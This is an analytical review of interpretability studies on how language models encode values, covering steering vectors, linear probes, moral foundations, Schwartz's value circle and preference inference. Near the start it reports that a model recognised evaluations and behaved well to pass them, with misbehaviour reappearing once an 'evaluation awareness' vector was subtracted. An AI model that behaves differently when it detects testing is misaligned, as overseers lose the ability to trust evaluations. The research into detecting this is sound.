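Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes something close to the engineering view. It no longer has near-complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal, and it now judges methods by whether they succeed on concrete tasks. On this view, a steering vector that reliably produces the intended effect is useful even if other vectors could produce it too.

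Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 provide the main example. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a vector for "evaluation awareness", derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind comments that "partial understanding sufficed".

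But a footnote in the same post raises the identifiability problem. The vector might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doesn't think this happened but calls it an important confounder to check. The 8% reflects the unsteered model's tendencies only if the vector changed the model's awareness of being tested without separately changing its willingness to misbehave.

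Joshi and colleagues similarly argue, in reply to the pragmatic view, that success on a test task supports conclusions beyond that task only if it rules out other explanations that would also succeed there but fail elsewhere. They agree, though, that different uses need different degrees of identification. Steering may only require identifying a subspace that contains several related concepts, while editing a specific piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual elements.

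The same distinction applies to values. A company that wants its model to give fairer advice can use a vector that mixes fairness with care, if it has checked the side effects and finds them acceptable. But a researcher who subtracts a "fairness" vector to measure how much the model's advice depends on fairness can't use such a mixture, because the result would also include the effect of removing care.

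## How far value directions overlap in the language models tested

Three studies have each tested a different way that two values can overlap in a language model. The first tested whether one value influences the model's judgments about another. The second tested whether the model's directions for the two values point nearly the same way, and the third whether the directions are distinct but arranged differently from the values in psychological theory. Each study's measures reveal little about the other two possibilities.

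### Good deeds, good grammar and high prices

*Value Entanglement* tests whether models confuse moral value with grammatical correctness or price. The researchers wrote 17 sentences about actions, ranging from donating a kidney to planning an attack on a crowd. They made four versions of each, with more and more grammatical errors, which gave 68 sentences whose morality and grammar vary independently. A second set of 68 keeps the grammar correct and adds an irrelevant object at one of four price levels. In the kidney sentence, for example, a nurse's watch may be a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega.

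One group of people rated the first set for morality and another rated it for grammar, both from −10 to 10. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.05, compared with 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B. The model gave a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children a grammar score of −3.77, while people gave it 8.22. It gave 9.29 to a sentence with a grammatical error, about using "retirement saving" to fund clean water, which people scored 4.95. On the second set, the correlation between the model's moral and economic ratings was 0.73.

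Morality influenced the model's other judgments, but they had almost no influence on its moral judgments. The model's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings and only 0.06 with their grammar ratings. Its grammar ratings correlated at 0.72 with people's grammar ratings and 0.45 with their moral ratings. Grammatical errors did not lower the model's moral ratings of good deeds, as they would have if it rated deeds and sentences on a single scale of goodness.

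The comparison with people is weaker for prices. No people rated the economic value of the objects, so the model is compared with retail prices, which had a correlation of 0.05 with morality. People's guesses about the price of a watch might also depend on the story around it. The model's correlation of 0.73 therefore shows that it is wrong about prices, but not that people would do better.

The two confusions don't always occur together. The table shows how strongly each model's grammar ratings correlate with people's moral ratings, and how strongly its economic ratings correlate with its own moral ratings.

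| Model | Weights | Grammar and morality | Economic value and morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Open | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Open | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | Closed | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Closed | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Closed | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0.06 | 0.00 |

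GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite confused morality with price but not with grammar, while Gemma 3 27B confused it with grammar but not with price. GPT-3.5, an older closed model, confused morality with grammar more strongly than any open model in the table, although *Value Entanglement* describes this confusion as absent from closed models.

The wording of the question also matters. The economic prompt asked for a rating of the sentence "in terms of the value of the purchasable good". When the researchers defined economic value as market price, independent of moral or emotional connotations, the correlation stayed significant in only 5 of the 19 models that had shown it. For Qwen2.5 72B it fell from 0.57 to 0.13. Some models may have misinterpreted the original question. Adding a definition was less effective against the grammar confusion, which remained in 6 of 11 models. Worked examples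 made it worse in Qwen2.5 7B, raising the correlation from 0.48 to 0.72. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the grammar confusion from all 11 models and left the economic confusion in only 4 of 19. Most of these models can therefore distinguish the values, even though they mix them when rating without step-by-step reasoning.

### The same confusion in the activations

The researchers computed a difference-of-means vector for each kind of value. For morality, they used 48 sentences about virtuous acts and 48 about harmful ones. They then scored every test sentence by the dot product of its last token's activation with each vector.

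In layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the moral and grammar scores had a correlation of 0.75. The influence was again one-way, since the grammar scores depended on both morality and grammar but the moral scores depended on morality alone. The economic scores were less consistent across layers. Their correlation with the moral scores was 0.37 in layer 9 but −0.80 in layer 17, and Gemma-2 9B and Mistral Small 24B showed similar reversals. The two layers would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model represents good deeds as expensive, and neither alone can explain the model's ratings.

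These scores also use value vectors as if they were readouts, so the scores for grammar and morality could be highly correlated even if the two could be decoded separately from the network.

The ablation experiment provides more direct evidence that morality interferes with the other judgments. Standard ablation removes the component along a vector. *Value Entanglement* found that this did not work reliably, so it subtracted twice the component along each vector, which reverses it. Reversing the moral component in Qwen2.5 7B lowered the correlation between its moral ratings and human norms from 0.92 to 0.68. It also raised the correlation between economic ratings and prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer and improved grammar ratings. Ratings of animal sizes and other unrelated qualities did not change.

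Doubling the ablation reverses the direction instead of removing it. A simple model suggests that this worked better because the "morality" vector carried only part of the moral signal. Suppose a grammar rating equals g + k·m, where g is the sentence's grammar, m is its morality and k is the size of the leak, and that a share p of the leak passes through the ablated direction. Removing the direction shrinks the leak to (1 − p)k, while reversing it gives (1 − 2p)k. If p is 1, removal eliminates the leak, while reversal changes its sign, so that bad deeds look more grammatical. If p is one half, reversal eliminates the leak. Reversal beats removal only when p is below two-thirds. The researchers also suspect that the language model encodes morality redundantly, but say they are not certain why doubling worked better.

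### Six moral foundations

Reblitz-Richardson compares six moral foundations that are much closer to each other than morality is to grammar or price: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 moral sentences and matched each with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe on 32 of these pairs to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones, and used the probe's weights as the foundation's direction. The main model was OLMo-2 1B. Two larger related models, one of which uses only some of its parts for each token, gave similar results.

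The study distinguishes three patterns. In collapse, all six directions nearly coincide, because the model detects moral content without distinguishing the foundations. In isolation, the directions are at right angles to one another. In integration, they are distinct but share a component, and the angles between them reflect how the foundations relate.

In layers 6 to 15, the mean cosine between pairs of value directions was between 0.23 and 0.27, and at layer 7 every pair had a cosine between 0.19 and 0.33. Reblitz-Richardson classifies this as integration. If the directions share one common part and are otherwise at right angles, a cosine of 0.26 means the common part accounts for 26% of each direction's squared length.

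Two comparisons suggest that this overlap is not simply a product of the method. Six non-moral concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) tested in the same way had a mean cosine of only 0.013. The mean cosine of the moral directions also changed with training, rising from 0.06 in the untrained network to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then slowly falling to 0.29 by step 36,000. But the method can create overlap. When six non-moral concepts shared one set of neutral sentences instead of each having its own, their mean cosine was 0.53, twice that of the moral directions.

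The six foundations all belong to one subject, while the concepts in the non-moral control (tense, topic and sentiment) have little to do with one another. Six sports or six kinds of weather would be a fairer comparison, and their directions might also share a component. Without such a control, 0.26 could be typical of any family of related concepts.

Comparing probe weights can also be misleading, because their cosines can differ from those of the value vectors. In the two-neuron network, the care and fairness vectors have a cosine of 0.71, but their exact readouts have a cosine of −0.71 because each readout has to cancel the other value. Differences of means from the OLMo texts had a mean cosine of 0.41 in the first layer, so exact readouts for the six foundations would tend to have negative cosines. The probes' positive cosines suggest that each probe uses a signal common to all moral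 text. Their training allowed this, since the care probe, for example, only had to distinguish care from neutral text, not from fairness. A general detector of moral content could also have achieved the near-perfect accuracies for all six foundations.

The foundations may still be separable. If each pair of the six value vectors really has a cosine of 0.41, exact readouts exist for each foundation, with only about 20% more noise than if the vectors were orthogonal. To find these readouts, a researcher would have to train each probe to distinguish its foundation from the others as well.

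### What six directions from small samples can show

Each probe had 2,048 weights but only 64 training sentences, so it could have fitted almost any labels, and many different directions would have fitted the real ones. Reblitz-Richardson checked stability by redrawing the pairs at random, with repeats, and retraining the probe 200 times. In layers 6 to 15, the average cosine similarity between the new directions and the original was above 0.8, with one marginal exception. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because each redrawn set contains about 63% of the original pairs.

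The study also estimated directions in OLMo-2 7B from a second collection of texts, five published vignettes per foundation, and compared them with the directions from the original sentences. The two directions for each foundation had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21, while different foundations had a mean cosine of 0.41 within the original collection and 0.62 within the vignettes. The care and loyalty directions from one collection would therefore typically be more alike than the care directions from the two collections. However, five vignettes give a noisy estimate, and both calculations used a shared neutral baseline, which inflates overlap within a collection. The consistently positive cosines between collections give some support to Reblitz-Richardson's view that the directions reflect the model rather than the data, but their small size suggests that much of each direction comes from the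 particular texts.

The low cosines between the directions rule out collapse. The study also reports that the directions span five effective dimensions at every layer and treats this as ruling out collapse, but it would be true even if the directions were nearly identical. The calculation first subtracts the average of the six directions, so they sum to zero and can span at most five dimensions. Six nearly identical directions with small random differences would also score five, because the subtraction removes what they have in common.

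The study also could not settle whether the network follows the theory's division into individualizing and binding foundations. There are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would have a p-value of 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The observed p-values were between 0.40 and 0.80, and the theory's split did not rank above fourth of the ten at any layer. The most frequent grouping put care with sanctity, which the theory places in different groups. When an algorithm clustered the activations of moral texts without labels, the clusters were also almost unrelated to the foundations, although unsupervised clusters needn't match the underlying factors.

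### Dilemmas between two foundations

Claude wrote 20 dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations, such as one in which a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain (care against authority). For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to distinguish the dilemmas from neutral text, then measured how much of the probe's direction lay in the plane spanned by the two foundations' directions.

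At the best layer for each pair, the average share was 12% of the squared length, compared with 4% for planes of two uninvolved foundations and 0.1% for a random direction. Dilemmas that shared a foundation also had more similar directions, with a mean cosine of 0.273 compared with 0.196 for the rest. A permutation test that shuffled the foundation labels gave a p-value of 0.0001. The directions therefore carry some information about which foundations are involved.

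The study's abstract describes the remaining 88% as a representation of moral tension itself, but it could also come from the style of the texts, since the dilemmas are short stories and the single-foundation texts are plain statements. The sharp separation between dilemmas and single foundations disappeared in a comparison restricted to the space of the six foundation directions. Noise also matters. Care directions from the two collections had a cosine of 0.19, so one accounts for under 4% of the other's squared length even though no conflict is involved. A better test of tension would compare each dilemma with a story in the same style where both foundations matter but agree.

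### Twenty values around the circle

Abootorabi and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of value directions matches Schwartz's circle. They assembled about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses one of 20 values and another meant to be neutral. They then used seven steering methods to extract vectors from 200 of these questions per value.

The researchers compare two tables of similarities. The theoretical table contains the cosines that the circle predicts, from 0.95 for neighbours to −1 for opposites. For the empirical table, they subtract the average of the 20 vectors from each vector, scale the results to length one and compute their cosines. A rank correlation measures how closely the order of the 190 pairs of values matches between the two tables. The results below are for Qwen3.5-9B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into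 an assistant.

| Method | How it finds the vector | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Activation Steering | Contrast, through a sparse autoencoder | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | Contrast (difference of means) | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| SphericalSteer | Contrast, applied as a rotation | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ODESteer | Contrast, applied in many small steps | 0.27 | 0.21 |
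| No steering | Average activation of the value's texts | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| BiPO | Optimises the model's output | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| OPT | Optimises the model's output | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| COLD-Steer | Optimises the model's output | 0.03 | −0.06 |

The methods that contrast activations partly recover the circle, unlike those that optimise the output. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar difference between methods. Many vectors can produce the same answer, so optimising only for the answer may yield any of them, whereas a difference of means depends on how activations vary between real texts. Even the best correlation, 0.51, is moderate and leaves about three-quarters of the variation in the order of the pairs unexplained.

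Abootorabi and colleagues say that the two families of methods steer about equally well, which is roughly true on Qwen but not on Llama. On Qwen, the optimised vectors raised the choice of the intended answer by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, and the contrast-based ones raised it by 9.4 to 11.7. On Llama, the optimised vectors raised it by 6 to 7.5 points, while three of the four contrast-based methods raised it by more than 17.

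They also steered with each value in turn and measured the effect on all the others. With contrast-based vectors, the effect tended to decline with distance around the circle. The correlation between closeness and average effect was 0.33 to 0.83 on Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 on Llama. For the optimised vectors, it was 0.08 to 0.20 on Qwen and negative on Llama. Across methods and models, a vector set's fit to the circle predicted this pattern slightly better than its steering strength did, but this is based on only 14 combinations.

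Before computing these figures, the researchers subtracted each vector's average effect and each outcome's average gain. A vector that raised all 20 values by ten points would therefore score zero on every value. When the paper says that steering suppresses opposed values, those values may only have risen less than average.

### What subtracting the mean removes

Subtracting the average vector has the same drawback for the angles. If 20 vectors overlapped as much as Mittal and colleagues' compliance vectors, with a mean cosine of 0.94, the average would account for about 94% of their squared length. Subtracting it would leave only the other 6%, which could still form a perfect circle. If the 20 vectors have equal length after the subtraction, their average cosine is exactly −1/19, or about −0.05, however much they overlapped before. The theoretical table has the same average, so the subtraction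 makes the vectors' cosines comparable with it, but the comparison can no longer distinguish collapse from isolation.

The discarded part probably has a meaning here. Gemma wrote most of the "neutral" answers by following one of six strategies, such as giving a counterexample or warning of side effects, so many of them argue against the proposal that the other answer supports. Every value vector may therefore contain the same contrast between support and objection. The vectors could also share a contrast between human and machine writing, because people wrote most of the supporting answers. The circle still appeared when a model paraphrased all the texts, so it doesn't depend on their original wording, but steering with the full vectors would still add whatever they have in common.

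### 190 pairs from 20 vectors

The reported p-value for the correlation of 0.51 is about 10⁻¹³. The calculation treats the 190 pairs of values as independent observations, but they come from only 20 vectors, and each vector appears in 19 pairs. An error in the vector for hedonism, for example, would change 19 similarities at once.

A permutation test would allow for this by shuffling the 20 value names among the vectors, recomputing the correlation each time, and counting how often it is at least as strong as with the real order. Reblitz-Richardson used this kind of test for the dilemmas. The correct p-value for the circle could be many orders of magnitude larger than the reported one. The result is probably not a fluke, because Abootorabi and colleagues found much the same correlations with entirely different examples (0.45 for the sparse method and 0.44 for the difference of means).

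Their additional test on moral foundations is less conclusive. With contrast-based vectors, the average cosine was 0.04 to 0.10 higher within the individualizing and binding groups than between them. This seems to contradict Reblitz-Richardson, but the two studies use different versions of moral foundations theory. The newer version puts two foundations in one group and four in the other. Only 15 such splits are possible, so a permutation test on one model could not give a p-value below 1/15, or 0.067, even if the theory's split ranked first among them.

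### What the directions might share

Several things could produce a component common to many value directions. Each explanation makes a prediction that a suitable control can test.

| Explanation | Prediction | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A general good–bad axis | Moral directions overlap with those for other kinds of good | Good and bad examples with no moral content |
| Emotional tone | Pleasant and unpleasant texts give the same overlap | Vary tone while morality stays fixed |
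| A compliance signal | Overlap depends on whether answers follow instructions | Plain descriptions, or instructions unrelated to values |
| Overlap in the data | Overlap falls when each text expresses one value | Texts with a single label, and a second collection |

The models' behaviour in *Value Entanglement* counts against a single good–bad axis as the whole explanation. Such an axis should cause confusion in both directions, and a model that confuses morality with grammar should also confuse it with price. The non-moral control in OLMo is less clear evidence against it. Sentiment and grammaticality both have a good and a bad end, but the 0.013 is an average over 15 pairs, and a cosine of 0.2 between those two concepts alone would be enough to produce it. The cosines between the moral directions and the sentiment direction would be more useful. The moral directions in that study also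 contrast moral text with neutral text, so their common part may show only that a text is about morality, without distinguishing good from bad.

To test the role of emotional tone, *Value Entanglement* used morally neutral scenes ranging from a hot bath to a decomposing rat. In the 11 models that confused grammar with morality, grammar ratings had a mean correlation of 0.18 with pleasantness and 0.37 with morality, so tone seems to explain only part of the confusion. Tone is a more likely explanation for the confusion over prices. In Qwen2.5 7B, economic ratings correlated more strongly with pleasantness (0.85) than with morality (0.73).

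The researchers then wrote new scenes that paired good deeds with unpleasant circumstances and bad deeds with pleasant ones. After they adjusted for tone, the model's moral ratings still had correlations of 0.30 with grammar and 0.46 with economic value, so morality has an effect separate from tone, at least in this model. Wicked and ungrammatical sentences are both improbable, but that alone does not explain why the model rates them similarly. Among sentences matched for probability, the correlation between moral and grammar ratings was still 0.40. All of these controls used ratings rather than activations. Reblitz-Richardson says the main control still to run is the equivalent test for directions, which would use emotional but non-moral texts and matched neutral ones.

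None of the three studies tested directly for a compliance signal, but it can't be the only source of overlap. The OLMo models had no instruction tuning and read single sentences that contained no requests, yet their moral directions still overlapped. *Value Entanglement* likewise found that moral and grammar scores were correlated both before and after instruction tuning. Tuning can still change the overlap a lot. In Mistral Small 24B, it changed the correlation between moral and economic scores at one layer by 1.31, so the correlation must have changed sign. To isolate compliance, a researcher could derive a direction from instructions unrelated to values, such as a request for a two-sentence answer, and measure how much of what the value vectors share lies along it.

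Overlap in the data is hardest to rule out as an explanation for the Schwartz circle. Most of the questions come from about 9,300 arguments, which yielded some 25,500 examples, so the average argument was used for nearly three values. If arguments about one value often involve its neighbours on the circle, each value's vector will point partly towards those of its neighbours, and the circle will appear even if the network encodes every value separately. When Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis on examples chosen, where possible, to have a single label, the correlation on Qwen fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for the sparse method and from 0.46 to 0.32 for the difference of means.

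The paper notes that the correlation for plain activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, and attributes part of the decline to the change in sample. But plain activations are averages over the same texts, so mixed labels would inflate that correlation too. About half of the new sample still had several labels. So some of the circular structure probably comes from the texts, and the experiment doesn't show how much would remain if every text expressed only one value.

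### Mostly small, open models

All the evidence from activations comes from models with open weights, because outsiders can't inspect the activations of closed models. The largest model in the moral foundations study has 7 billion parameters, and the largest in each of the other two studies has about 32 billion. Size matters for at least one result. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the fit of the difference-of-means vectors to Schwartz's circle rose from 0.25 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.46 at 9 billion, but the much larger Gemma-4-31B reached only 0.38.

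For closed models, *Value Entanglement* used the companies' embedding models as a substitute for activations. The grammar scores from OpenAI's embedding model correlated at 0.68 with people's moral ratings but only 0.14 with their grammar ratings. GPT-5.4's own ratings did not mix grammar with morality in this way. GPT-5.4 may represent the two kinds of value more separately than the embedding model does, or it may have a similar overlap that later layers correct. Its ratings can't show which is true, because the smaller models also gave sound grammar ratings once they reasoned step by step.

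## From the value concepts a model encodes to the values it acts on

A fairness direction that passed every test so far would show that a model encodes fairness separately from care and loyalty, but not that the model values fairness. To predict human writing, a language model has to represent greed and cruelty as well as kindness, so a "cruelty" direction alone wouldn't show that the model is cruel.

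The claim that a model "has" fairness can mean four things, each of which needs its own test.

| Claim about the model | Test |
|---|---|
| It encodes fairness | A readout tracks how fair the outcome in a text is |
| It judges by fairness | Its answers to "Is this fair?" depend on that encoding |
| It expresses fairness when asked | It answers that fairness matters, or argues for the fair side |
| Fairness moves its choices | It chooses differently when only the fairness of an option changes |

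Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others. Some models in *Value Entanglement* could judge grammar well, but morality distorted their ratings unless they reasoned step by step. A model could also favour fair outcomes without mentioning fairness.

### From abstract descriptions to events and decisions

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's encoding of an abstract value also responds to concrete cases. They used six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and ten values: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. For each value, they collected 800 short passages discussing general statements, half of them about the value. GPT-4o scored each word's relevance to the value, and they trained a linear probe to predict those scores from the activations.

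They then applied the probes to descriptions of events and to the reasoning behind decisions. For instance, a story about children who spend hours deciphering an old diary involves curiosity without using the word. In all six models, probes scored higher on texts about their own value than on texts about the other nine. This is good evidence that the models encode something common to a value's definition and its instances. But values such as patriotism and rest are easy to tell apart, so the test is less demanding than one that includes closer values, such as care and fairness.

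To steer the model, Zhang and colleagues added a probe's weights to its activations while it read a text. This changed whether the model judged an event relevant to the value and which of two actions it chose, but had no significant effect on its judgments about the abstract descriptions. The researchers suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors.

A simpler explanation also fits their data. The models were already nearly certain about most of the abstract descriptions, whereas the researchers had removed such clear-cut items from the other two tests. Suppose steering adds 1 to the log odds that the model answers "relevant". A probability of 50% then rises to 73%, but a probability of 99.9% rises only to 99.96%. Steering could therefore seem to have no effect on the abstract descriptions even if it changed the log odds equally in all three tests. Comparing changes in log odds,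 or removing the clear-cut items from all three tests, could show whether abstract judgments really are more stable.

Adding an "equality" vector can make a model choose the more equal option. This is an intervention result on the causal ladder, so equality may still have no influence on the model's ordinary choices. The value vectors of Jin and colleagues leave the same question open.

### Values expressed with and without instructions

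Developers often use a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, to tell a model which values to express. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* compares the values a model expresses when prompted with those it expresses unprompted. The researchers collected answers to 26,334 real user queries related to Schwartz's ten values, once with no system prompt and once with a prompt to prioritise a value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. A difference of means then gave an "intrinsic" vector and a "prompted" vector for each value.

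In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two vectors for the same value had a positive cosine. To measure each vector's separate effect, the researchers removed the part that lay along the other vector and steered with the remainder. The table shows the increase in the target value's score, averaged across ten values and five languages.

| Vector added | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free answers (10-point scale) |
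|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the prompted direction | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the intrinsic direction | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the prompted vector kept 73% of its effect and the intrinsic vector kept 27%. In free answers, each kept about half. The prompted vector therefore shows more independent strength when the model has to pick a rating than when it writes in its own words.

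Part of that strength seems to come from a general signal to comply in the prompted vectors, which has little to do with values and resembles the signal that dominated the vectors of Mittal and colleagues. When the researchers subtracted each intrinsic vector from the matching prompted one, the ten differences had a mean cosine of 0.48. Adding their average made models better at following unrelated instructions, such as using a particular grammatical gender in a translation, but did not help with strict formatting rules that the models could not already follow. A model's statement that it prizes tradition, made after a prompt to do so, may therefore mostly reflect compliance.

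The neurons that contribute to the vectors differ in a similar way. Neurons specific to the intrinsic side of achievement tend to respond to personal projects, effort and setbacks. Those specific to the prompted side of security respond to words such as "warning" and "threat".

To study what the two vectors have in common, the researchers computed a "shared axis" for each value. This axis lies midway between the vectors if they have the same length and a positive cosine, and close to the longer one if their lengths differ greatly. The method returns an axis even for two nearly unrelated vectors, so the axis itself is no evidence that they share anything. A better sign is that the ten shared axes roughly reproduced Schwartz's circle, while the axes for the differences did not.

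"Intrinsic" here means only that no system prompt named the value. The model may still have expressed the value because of the user's question, since almost any helpful answer about career ambitions will mention achievement. The intrinsic vectors therefore describe how a model expresses values in conversation, and a researcher would need other evidence to show that the model prioritizes achievement when it conflicts with something else.

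### A utility function fitted to choices

Researchers can also start from a model's choices and look for their source in its activations. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered models two tasks at a time and let them complete whichever they chose. The 6,000 tasks included real user requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, used 10,000 tasks.

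The earlier report gives each task a utility μ, chosen so that

P(the model picks A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard Gaussian. If two tasks have equal utility, the model picks each half the time. If their utilities differ by one, it picks the better one 84% of the time. With about 15 comparisons per task, the utilities from three repeat runs had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones. The model, Gemma-3-27B, liked mathematics and fiction and avoided harmful requests.

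The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activation after it read only that task. In the later paper, the probe's predictions correlated with measured utilities at 0.87 on new tasks and 0.83 on topics left out of training.

A probe could do well on this test by detecting a task's topic rather than the model's preference for it. If a model usually chooses mathematics tasks, a probe that recognises mathematics will predict many of its choices. The researchers therefore trained similar probes on text embeddings, which represent a task's content but not Gemma's preference for it. In the earlier report, these probes reached a correlation of 0.35 on new topics, compared with 0.82 for the probe trained on Gemma's activations. The later paper used a much stronger embedding model, but the probes trained on the models' own activations still did better.

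### Changing the preference but not the task

If a probe tracks preferences, its score for the same task should change when the model's preference changes. Gilg and colleagues tested this by adding instructions such as "You hate cheese" before tasks about cheese. On the targeted tasks, changes in the probe's score correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.95.

In a harder version, the prompt described the model as loving cheese but finding mathematics tedious, and the task was a mathematics problem about cheese. The correlation across such conflicts was still 0.88. The prompts did not specify how to weigh the two attitudes, so the probe seems to follow how the model resolved the conflict. Another test changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography from expressing fascination with a subject to expressing dislike of it. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the probe ranked the task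 about that subject first among 50.

One test used a persona that enjoys cruelty. By default, the probe scored harmful answers 4.52 points below benign ones, but under the cruel persona it scored them 1.15 points above. For a probe on text embeddings, the gap only shrank, from −3.23 to −1.01. The first probe's reversal counts against the idea that it only detects harmful content.

The reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the activation at the end of the model's answer. The gap shrank without reversing at the end of the user's request, and at both positions in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. A probe trained on the default assistant had a correlation of −0.16 with this character's choices in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* and 0.24 in the later paper, which used a different set of tasks and read the activations at a slightly different place.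 The probe follows ordinary changes of preference well, but the evidence that it follows a complete reversal is mixed.

The probe may also track something broader than preference. In Gemma, it separated true statements from false ones by about 1.9 standard deviations, although nobody had trained it to do so. A general signal of approval or assent could explain both results.

### A lever that the model can do without

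In Gemma, the researchers added the probe's direction to the words of one task and subtracted it from the words of the other. Across the range of strengths they tested, the model's chance of choosing the steered task went from about 1% to 99%. An earlier attempt had shifted borderline choices by only 17 percentage points. In Qwen, the probe was more accurate, but steering along its direction shifted choices by only 6 points. The Qwen pilot used just ten pairs of tasks, but it suggests that a probe can be accurate without giving any control over the model's choices.

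Removing the direction from Gemma's activations left 98 to 99% of its pairwise choices unchanged, even at the layer where steering worked best. Removing a random direction was more disruptive, leaving 75 to 96% unchanged, which is strange for a control because a random direction should carry very little of any particular signal. Gilg and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the model spreads the computation of its choices over many directions. They also concede that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to reveal much. They claim only that a direction exists that predicts and steers preferences, not that it is the only one.

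The direction affected the model's stated preferences differently from its choices. In the earlier report, adding the direction to the words of a task had no noticeable effect on how the model rated that task, but adding it where the model's turn begins moved the ratings from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good". A model's rating of a task and its choice of that task may therefore depend on the same direction at different points in the computation.

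None of this isolates fairness, because a utility measures how much a model favours a task, whatever the reason. Isolating fairness would require having the model choose between options that differ only in fairness.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

The equation for utilities assumes that a model tends to choose what it values more. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't support this assumption. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but its argument applies to any agent.

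"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) defines an agent's policy, π, as what the agent does in every situation. A reward function R represents what the agent wants, and a planner p turns those wants into actions, so π = p(R). The paper proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore the reward function and always output π.

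Suppose a model advises families on inheritances and always recommends an equal split over an unequal one.

| Reward for equal split | Reward for unequal split | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Choose the option with the higher reward |
| 0 | 1 | Choose the option with the lower reward |
| 0 | 0 | Recommend the equal split, whatever the rewards |

The same advice could come from a model that values equality, one that opposes equality but always acts against its own wishes, or one that wants nothing and follows a rule. Watching the model in other situations does not show which description is correct, because each can be extended to cover whatever the model does there.

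More cases would help resolve an ordinary ambiguity, such as whether the model's goal is equality or fewer complaints, but only if we assume that it pursues its goals competently.

The problem also arises with less peculiar planners. Suppose the model recommends the equal split 80% of the time, and that

P(equal split) = 1/(1 + exp(−βr)),

where r is how much more it values the equal split and β is how reliably it acts on its values. The 80% fixes the product βr at 1.39. A mild preference that the model follows reliably (r = 1.39, β = 1) fits exactly as well as one ten times stronger that it follows badly (r = 13.9, β = 0.1). So does a preference for the unequal split with β = −1. The equation for task utilities gives a definite answer because it fixes the size of the noise and assumes that higher utility makes a choice more likely.

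Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the odd pairs in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any such program also determines the policy, which is p applied to R. A short addition then turns the policy into one of the odd pairs, by rewarding whatever the agent does or by making the planner ignore its input. The programs for the odd pairs are therefore never much longer than the program for the simplest explanation. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also takes only a short addition, so an agent's true values and their exact opposite are about equally simple.

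This depends on a programming language in which those additions are short. They also argue, without proof, that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the odd ones, because it has to specify all of the agent's biases. They conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. People can infer one another's preferences because they share such assumptions.

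*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares these pairs to two physical theories that make identical predictions. Choosing between such theories makes no practical difference in physics, but it can matter a great deal with values. Someone who wanted to give the agent what it wants would do opposite things for an agent that values equality and for one that dislikes equality but perversely acts against that dislike. The difference can also matter if further training changes the planner but not the goals.

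### What activations add

Researchers with access to a model's activations can rule out some of these explanations. Suppose the inheritance model computes a score for each option, and a later layer picks the option with the higher score. Swapping the two scores will then flip the advice. If the model followed a rule instead, it would have no scores that mattered to the outcome. Interventions can therefore distinguish a model that evaluates options from one that doesn't, even if the two give identical advice.

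A researcher who calls the score a measure of what the model values still has to assume something about what makes a representation a valuation. Gilg and colleagues propose three conditions: the representation predicts the model's preferences across contexts, it changes when those preferences change, and altering it changes what the model chooses. These conditions rule out the perverse planner by definition, since whatever pushes the model towards an option counts as favouring it. The definition is reasonable, but it is a decision about what "value" means, which no experiment could settle.

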